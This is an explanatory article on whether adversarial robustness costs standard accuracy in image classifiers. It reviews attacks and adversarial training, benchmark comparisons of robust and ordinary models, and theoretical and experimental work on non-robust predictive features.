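# Do adversarial robustness and accuracy trade off? Theory, measurements, and the evidence from shape and texture bias

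## What accuracy, robustness and a fundamental trade-off mean

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the correct label when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes such as "dog" or "truck", and they mostly lack this ability after ordinary training. Researchers can train more robust classifiers, but these usually mislabel more ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models and found that their average accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable, partly because "unavoidable" can mean several things.

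An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in the photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labelled the altered picture a gibbon (described in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

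Such tiny shifts work because they all push the same way. During training, a network has a loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by ε in that direction, a method they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

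Suppose a classifier just computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. The attack then changes the sum by ε·m·n. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a very small ε can still change the sum by a large amount.

### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the budget

Let f be a classifier, and let x and y be an image and its correct label, drawn at random from some data distribution. Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the probability that the classifier labels the unmodified image correctly:

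standard accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

Robust accuracy asks for more:

robust accuracy = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ ]

Here δ is a perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values, and Δ is the threat model, the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Most research uses one of two sets, each defined by a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ set contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The ℓ2 set contains every δ whose Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), is at most ε.

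RobustBench, the public ranking from which Bunzel took the models, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. It also ranks CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two kinds of budget allow quite different attacks, so a robust accuracy means very little without its norm and ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, which is half its range.

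A classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its own standard accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged (δ = 0). This limit follows from the definitions and is separate from the trade-off, which is about whether the most robust classifiers must have lower standard accuracy than other classifiers reach.

The Bayes classifier assigns every input its most probable label. No classifier has higher standard accuracy on the same distribution, though even the Bayes classifier makes errors where the same input can belong to either of two classes. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls a classifier with the lowest possible error under attack an adversarial Bayes classifier. A distribution forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when no single classifier has both the highest possible standard accuracy and the lowest possible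 error under attack.

### Attacks, adversarial training and AutoAttack

The formula for robust accuracy covers more perturbations than anyone could try one by one. Researchers search for a harmful one instead, by looking for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. FGSM does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and corrects course after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8 on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a step of 2:

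1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Add 2 to each value where the gradient is positive and subtract 2 where it is negative.
4. Bring any value that has moved more than 8 from its original back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, then check whether the classifier gets the final image wrong.

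For example, a pixel with value 120 may move between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In symbols, where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the data, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

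The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which in practice the trainer handles by running PGD against the current network on each batch of images. The trainer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss fall steadily.

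An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

Some defences fail less obviously, by leaving the attack without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can make the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow.

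Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of score differences that does not change when the scores are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail, and their settings are fixed so that the inventor of a defence cannot tune them badly.

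Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, on 49 published models without random components. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported. One CIFAR-10 defence with a standard accuracy of 93.52% kept 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack alone but 0.00% against the full ensemble. Anyone who relied on the single attack would have concluded that the trade-off had nearly vanished. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench therefore lists the best known accuracy for each defence next to the AutoAttack figure.

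### Four claims behind "robustness costs accuracy"

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. In the dispute about accuracy, it helps to group computation with algorithms and to add a possibility missing from the list, a badly chosen threat model.

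The strongest claim is that, for a given distribution, no classifier of any size, however trained, has both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy. This can be proved for an artificial distribution, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs one where the conflict remains even with unlimited data. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so evidence there has to come from samples. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) derives the minimum error of any classifier under attack from the optimal transport cost of moving one class's distribution onto the other's. A high minimum would show that robust accuracy is limited, but would not by itself show a trade-off, because the classifier that reaches the limit might also have the best standard accuracy.

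A single classifier that is both accurate and robust on a distribution would refute the claim that the trade-off is fundamental for that distribution. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that human vision comes close to being such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle details that people ignore.

A weaker claim is that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but the available training data are not enough to identify it. If so, the accuracy loss should shrink as the training set grows, with the method and ε held fixed. A loss that remains even with a very large training set would suggest a different cause.

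The limit may instead lie in the model class or the training method. To test this, researchers can keep the data and ε fixed and change the network or its training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn to classify accurately in ordinary training gave every image the same label under PGD training, while larger networks did not. Since the data were the same, the failure came from the size of the network.

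Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no algorithm that uses only statistical averages of the data can find it efficiently. Most standard learning algorithms work this way. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks where robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run. These tasks are artificial, so they show that such obstacles are possible, but not whether they occur with photographs.

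The remaining claim is that the threat model is at fault because it may allow images whose correct label has changed. Benchmarks compute robust accuracy by comparing the classifier's output with the original image's label, so if the correct label has changed, a correct answer counts as an error. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case, in which an attacker who may change pixel values by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture uniformly grey. At ordinary budgets, people can look at the attacked images and judge whether the original label still fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of this kind for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of the attacked images.

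These claims are compatible. For instance, a shortage of data might explain most of the loss in accuracy at a small ε, while changed labels might explain more of it at a large ε.

### Two classes on a line

An example with single numbers as inputs shows how much depends on ε. Suppose that 70% of examples belong to class A and lie at 0, and 30% belong to class B and lie at 2. Half the gap between the classes is then 1. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers, worked out by hand.

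| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.9 | Robust, ε = 1.2 | Robust, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above 1.0, otherwise A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B above 1.5, otherwise A | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Always A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

As long as ε is below 1, accuracy and robustness do not conflict. An attacker cannot push an A up to 1 or a B down to 1, so a cutoff at 1 gives perfect accuracy and perfect robustness.

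Above 1, both an A and a B can end up at 1, and whatever label the classifier gives there is wrong for one of them. No classifier can be robust on both classes, so robust accuracy can't exceed 70%.

At ε = 1.2, standard accuracy still need not fall. The cut at 1.5 and the constant answer "A" both reach the maximum robust accuracy, and the cut also labels every unmodified example correctly. Frank found that classifiers in more general one-dimensional examples can also tie on robust error but differ in standard error, so choosing carefully among them can soften the trade-off.

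Once ε reaches 2, the full gap between the classes, one has to choose between accuracy and robustness, because an attacker can move an A exactly to where the Bs are. Any classifier that is perfect on unmodified inputs then has a robust accuracy of zero, and reaching 70% requires misclassifying every example of one class. One could equally object to the threat model at this point, since nothing distinguishes the moved A from a genuine B.

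Half the gap is no longer a sharp limit for real classes, which are spread out and may overlap. Let p_A and p_B be the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is, with B to the right of a cut at a. The best cut for standard accuracy satisfies p_A(a) = p_B(a). Frank's condition for the best robust cut is p_A(a − ε) = p_B(a + ε), because the attacker can move examples across the cut from up to ε away on either side.

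If two bell curves have equal width and weight, and ε is less than half the distance between their peaks, the midpoint satisfies both equations and there is no trade-off, even though the classes overlap. If A is more common, the two cuts differ. The robust cut lies further towards B than the standard one and keeps moving that way as ε grows, so choosing it lowers standard accuracy even when ε is tiny.

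### Corruptions and new data sources

"Robustness" also has two other common uses. Robustness to common corruptions means accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects or compression, which the tester applies without regard to the model. Robustness to new data sources means accuracy on images collected in another way, such as photographs from different places, or drawings. Neither involves a search for the worst change to each image, and the changes need not stay within a budget. Fog can alter most pixel values by far more than 8/255. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the related point that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural changes in the data do not imply. A classifier that relied more on shape and less on texture might, for example, cope better with fog and still fail against PGD.

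Goodfellow and colleagues compared training methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε reduced it only to 86.2%. The effects of random shifts mostly cancel when the network sums them, so training on them does little to protect it against adversarial shifts, whose effects add up.

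## How much accuracy robust models lose in practice

For comparison, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking from late 2020 includes one network with ordinary training, a WideResNet-28-10. This common design has 28 layers, most of them ten times as wide as in the basic version. The network labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A robust network of the same design from 2019 scores 89.69% on unmodified images and 59.53% under attack. Its standard accuracy is about 5 points lower, even though it had extra training data.

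Such side-by-side figures are rare, because papers on robust training mostly compare new robust networks with older robust ones. Bunzel built VanillaBench to compare robust models with ordinarily trained ("vanilla") ones. For each robust model, it gives the difference between the model's standard accuracy and a reference accuracy for ordinary models.

### The choice of reference

The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference, so Bunzel used several. Some come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results: the best accuracy on each dataset, the median, and the median of the top ten. Another is the best accuracy reached by the year the robust model appeared. For the architecture-matched reference, Bunzel used public code libraries and the papers that introduced the architectures to look up the accuracy of each robust model's architecture after ordinary training, and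 found at least an approximate match for 184 of the 186 models.

| Benchmark | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to matched architecture | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
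| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The gaps to the best standard model are larger because they include differences unrelated to robustness. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, while a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training reaches 96.0%, so 3.5 points of a robust WideResNet-28-10's gap are not due to adversarial training. On ImageNet, the best model is CoCa, an image-and-text model with 91.0% accuracy, whereas the median matched reference is 83.1%. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy might care about the larger gap, since it measures the accuracy they would give up, but the matched gap is closer to the accuracy lost to robustness itself.

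Comparing models from the same year barely changes the result, because ordinary models had already reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2019. Bunzel also excluded ordinary models that had used additional data, but the best accuracies stayed the same. That filter relies on a label in Papers with Code, and it evidently did not exclude CoCa, which was pretrained on a huge collection of other images.

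### Errors in the matched gaps

Only 90 of the 184 matches are direct. The other 94, all on the CIFAR benchmarks, use a related architecture as a proxy because the original has no published standard accuracy. For example, Bunzel found no figure for WideResNet-70-16 and used the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. With direct matches only, the CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly, to 7.9 points for ℓ∞ and 4.0 for ℓ2, while the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.0.

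The CIFAR-100 figure probably contains a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is much harder, and a WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on it. The comparison seems to use the CIFAR-10 number by mistake, so the 14.0 points from the ten direct matches are a safer estimate.

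Even directly matched models can differ in other ways. The WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% accuracy in VanillaBench and 94.78% in RobustBench's copy, so the details of ordinary training alone can change the gap by more than a percentage point. About a quarter of the robust models on the CIFAR ℓ∞ benchmarks used additional data, which probably hides some of the accuracy loss. For ImageNet, Bunzel took reference accuracies from the original training recipes rather than the improved ones now available, which also makes the gap look smaller.

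Some figure captions are wrong. One gives 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables show a mean of 87.49%. The tables are more trustworthy because their averages and gaps are consistent with each other. These problems leave the size of the average gap uncertain by a few points, but none comes close to reversing its sign.

### Robust models that match their baseline

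Bunzel reports three robust models that are more accurate than their matched references, two on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 (by 0.40 and 0.17 points) and one on ImageNet (by 0.39 points).

Both CIFAR-10 cases use proxies as references. The WideResNet-70-16 that is 0.17 points ahead is compared with a smaller WideResNet-40-8, and its lead amounts to 17 of the 10,000 test images. Among the nine direct matches on this benchmark, the closest is 0.84 points below its reference. Under the harder ℓ∞ attack, the closest direct match is 2.18 points below.

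The ImageNet case counts as a direct match, although Bunzel also matched some modified architectures to their standard versions. It would be a good case to test properly by training the same network on the same data with and without attacks. The 0.39-point difference is smaller than what a change of training recipe can produce.

### The most robust CIFAR-10 models

Bunzel names MeanSparse, a 2024 model, as the most robust against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy is 93.60% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, but a stronger attack has since reduced the latter to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks it second, behind a 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. That network is a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. These two models still led the ranking in April 2026.

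Newer work has not clearly passed them. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, added random noise to each image and then smoothed it before classification. Their best network had a standard accuracy of 90.12%. Its robust accuracy was 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that averages over many random draws so that the noise hinders the attacker less. A published network with the same architecture but without this preprocessing has 93.04% standard and 71.41% robust accuracy, so the preprocessing appears to trade some standard accuracy for robustness.

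However, the published network was trained on three times as much synthetic data, and Stalder and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to that and to small differences in training. They also trained a smaller network on the same data with and without the preprocessing, which raised standard accuracy from 90.12% to 90.52% and robust accuracy from 64.40% to 70.9%. These results come from single runs. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that RobustBench excludes random defences because stronger attacks often break them.

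Huang and colleagues report that using the internal features of an image generator as a training signal improves both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These gains are over earlier adversarial training, so they narrow the gap to ordinary networks but don't show that it has closed.

Among robust models, standard and robust accuracy usually improve together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models. The entry from Mądry and colleagues in the 2020 ranking has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader's standard accuracy is 6.5 points higher, and its robust accuracy is nearly 30 points higher. On ImageNet, the mean standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, although the best ordinary model was still more than 13 points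 ahead.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Comparisons between finished models mix up the effects of architecture, data and training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this by following the same network through training. They took a vision transformer (which processes an image as a set of patches) pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on smaller datasets. They compared seven fine-tuning methods, from adjusting every weight to training only the final layer. The five datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (objects in about 256 classes), and collections of bird species and dog breeds.

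None of the methods included adversarial training. Li and colleagues attacked the network every 50 training steps at first, and less often later, using 15-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps under most methods. Robust accuracy reached about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, while standard accuracy made its last gains.

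PGD can overestimate robustness, but this probably doesn't explain the decline. Networks tend to become more confident as they train, which weakens PGD and would make the decline look smaller than it is.

The tradeoff was steeper on some datasets than on others. Robust accuracy stayed fairly stable over the last 2 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, but fell sharply over the last 10 points on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that telling similar classes apart makes the network rely on finer and more fragile details, though they did not measure which details it used.

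The fine-tuning method also mattered. For each method, Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of accuracy and robustness reached during fine-tuning and measured the area under the curve. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.21 for BitFit, which adjusts only the constants added inside each layer, and 0.11 for adjusting every weight. On Caltech-256, a method that trains small added modules had the largest area, 0.34, compared with 0.26 for adjusting every weight. The data and starting network were the same, so some of the lost robustness must come from the method.

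Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one kind of image, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs or sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds rose along with ordinary test accuracy and then levelled off, declining only slightly late in training. Whatever makes a network lose adversarial robustness during fine-tuning doesn't seem to harm robustness to new kinds of images in the same way.

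### An early comparison of 18 networks

The idea that more accurate networks are easier to attack predates these benchmarks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 well-known ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% accuracy) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%). The strongest attacks in the study succeeded almost every time on all 18, so robust accuracy could not distinguish the networks, and the study instead measured how large a change the attack needed.

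Su and colleagues then picked out six networks on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness, and fitted a curve. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average ℓ∞ change needed was roughly

change needed = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy)

Halving the error rate lowers this by 0.029 · ln 2, or about 0.02, roughly 60% of the change that AlexNet could withstand.

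Any set of frontier networks would show this downward slope, because a network that is both less accurate and less robust than another is not on the frontier. The slope is therefore limited evidence of a trade-off. Away from the frontier, accuracy and robustness are less closely related. One small MobileNet had 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but was among the most vulnerable networks, while AlexNet was the most robust. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size for robustness.

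The formula also fails outside the range of the six networks. At an accuracy of about 88%, it gives zero as the change needed to cause a misclassification, which would mean that a network that accurate misclassifies unaltered images. Ordinary networks have since passed 90%.

### Correlation and necessity

The correlation between robustness and accuracy depends on which models are compared. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but the most robust of them are more accurate than the average robust model. Size, data and training methods vary along with robustness in both comparisons, so any of them could produce the correlation.

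The models are also an unrepresentative sample of what is possible. People enter RobustBench to achieve high robust accuracy, and nobody asked them to find the most robust network that loses no standard accuracy. Many use a training loss with an adjustable weight between ordinary and attacked images, so a model's standard accuracy partly reflects how much of it the makers were willing to give up.

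A better experiment would fix the network, the data and the length of training, and vary only ε. It could show that adversarial training lowers accuracy in that setting, but not that robust models must lose accuracy, because a different method might avoid the drop. That broader claim applies to every possible classifier, so supporting it takes evidence about the images themselves, such as whether an attacker can easily change some of the information that predicts their labels.

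## Predictive features that small perturbations can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues isolated the effect of ε by training the same kind of CIFAR-10 network with ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Standard accuracy fell from 92.20% with no attack in training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% as the budget grew. At 8/255, filling half of each training batch with unmodified images raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. On MNIST, a much easier dataset, training with a small ℓ2 budget of 0.5 did not reduce standard accuracy, which went from 99.31% to 99.41%.

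Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to properties of an image that predict its label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Ordinary training uses these properties, but robust training has to do without them. To show that this can force a trade-off, they built an artificial distribution where every quantity can be calculated.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

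Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers as features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the strong feature x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so averaging them cancels most of it. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

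An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06 can change each feature by up to 0.06. This is small compared with the noise in each weak feature, but the attacker can shift all 10,000 of them against the label at once. The mean of their average then moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

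As in the example of two classes on a line, the result depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.01, averaging still gives 97.7% robust accuracy and beats the strong feature on both measures. The strong feature is more robust only when ε exceeds about 0.014.

### The theorem and its proof

There might be a cleverer classifier that combines the features and does well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that there isn't. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is an error rate here, not a perturbation) and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

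robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

for any p from 0.5 up to but not including 1. The proof compares attacked inputs from one class with genuine inputs from the other.

1. Consider an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features of an attacked +1 example then have mean −η, exactly like those of a genuine −1 example.
2. Attacked +1 examples and genuine −1 examples now differ only in x₁. It equals +1 in a share p of the attacked +1 examples and in a share 1 − p of the genuine −1 examples. For x₁ = −1, the shares are the other way round.
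3. Any particular input is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times as common among attacked +1 examples as among genuine −1 examples.
4. When the classifier outputs +1 for such an input, it is right if the input is an attacked +1 example and wrong if it is a genuine −1 example. So its accuracy on attacked +1 examples is at most p/(1 − p) times its error rate on genuine −1 examples.
5. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaging over both classes gives the bound for this attack, and robust accuracy, which requires surviving every allowed attack, can't be higher.

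With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%. The strong feature reaches this bound, so the theorem can't be tightened there.

The argument applies to any classifier, however it was trained. It uses the exact probabilities instead of a sample, so unlimited training data would not help. The Bayes classifier for this distribution combines x₁ with the average and is right about 99.95% of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%.

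The theorem requires p to be less than 1. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier that used only that feature would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Adversarial training finds the robust solution in this setting. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear classifier trained with a standard loss, with the weak features made slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p up to 0.975. Ordinary training produces more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces exactly p on both. A weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the classifier's average margin for the correct label, but lets an attacker subtract up to εw, so when ε is larger than η, the weight lowers the average margin under attack.

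Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. After ordinary training, it gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. They then applied ordinary training using only the pixels most correlated with the label. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

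### From the theorem to photographs

To apply the result to real images, one needs a longer argument:

1. In the artificial distribution, no classifier is both nearly perfect on unmodified inputs and robust.
2. Photographs resemble that distribution. An allowed perturbation can reverse some of the information that predicts their labels, and the information it can't reverse predicts the labels less well.
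3. So any classifier with the best possible standard accuracy on photographs relies on information that an attacker can reverse.
4. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate because they do without this information.

The theorem establishes only the first step. The second step, that real data resemble the model, is an empirical premise. It requires both that photographs contain predictive information an attacker can reverse and that their robust information is not enough to determine every label. The first condition could hold without the second, as it would in the artificial distribution with p = 1. Critics dispute the second condition because images from different classes lie much further apart than an attacker can move them. The fourth step also needs separate evidence, since a shortage of data or a poor training method could also lower accuracy.

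Tsipras and colleagues can still explain a loss of accuracy if the second half of the premise is false and an accurate, robust classifier exists. Today's networks may get their accuracy from information that small perturbations can reverse, so they would lose some accuracy when robust training takes that information away. A better training method could in principle remove this loss.

### Gradients that people can interpret

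If robust networks use different information from ordinary ones, different pixels might affect their output. Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed the gradients as pictures, with only clipping and rescaling. The pictures look like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they follow edges and other recognisable parts of the object.

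They also attacked both kinds of network with budgets far larger than in training, such as an ℓ2 budget of 40 instead of 1 for a subset of ImageNet. The attack on an ordinary network produced what looks like a noisy copy of the original photograph. On a robust network, it often produced a picture that a person would place in another class. The 2026 paper *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* makes a similar comparison on medical scans and shows that the image regions a robust classifier relies on stay stable under attack and make more anatomical sense.

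Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people are insensitive to tiny pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore such changes comes to depend on what people see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, worked out a mathematical version. Suppose two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the difference between the means divided by the variance. It therefore gives a lot of weight to directions in which the data hardly vary (CIFAR-10 has many), even if the means are close together there. But an ℓ2 attacker can move an input just as far in these directions as in any other.

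Robust training has the same effect as overestimating the variance. If the true variance in some direction is v, the learned value is

v′ = v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c depends on ε and is zero without an attacker. With c = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. If the means differ equally in both directions, the narrow one had 100 times the weight of the wide one before robust training and has about 9 times the weight after it. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable choice of means, the robust classifier's gradient points more nearly from one class to the other. This would help explain why following it can turn a dog into something that looks like a cat.

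The evidence from real networks is visual, and Tsipras and colleagues call it exploratory. It suggests that ordinary and robust networks respond to different features, but it can't show whether the noisy-looking patterns in the gradients of ordinary networks help to classify new images or are just flaws in the network.

### Training on rebuilt and mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues designed two experiments to settle this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, its usefulness is its correlation with the label, and its robust usefulness is the same correlation after the attacker has done the worst possible:

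usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over allowed x′ of y · f(x′) ]

A useful, non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. In the artificial distribution with ε = 0.06, an attack reduces the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84. It reduces the usefulness of the weak features' rescaled average from 0.95 to −0.95.

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. To build a "robust dataset", they took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and went through the training images one by one:

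1. Record how the original image activates the network's second-to-last layer, whose outputs are the features that the final decision uses.
2. Pick another training image at random.
3. Adjust the pixels of this second image over 1,000 gradient steps, until it activates the layer in nearly the same way as the original.
4. Store the adjusted image with the original's label.

The features that the robust network uses now match the label. Other features come mostly from the randomly chosen image, so they should not predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each dataset without any attacks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

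| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a fairly robust network, so the robustness must have come from the data. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images. The new network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the rebuilt images differ from real ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 62.49% on unseen rebuilt images and 48.27% on the real test set.

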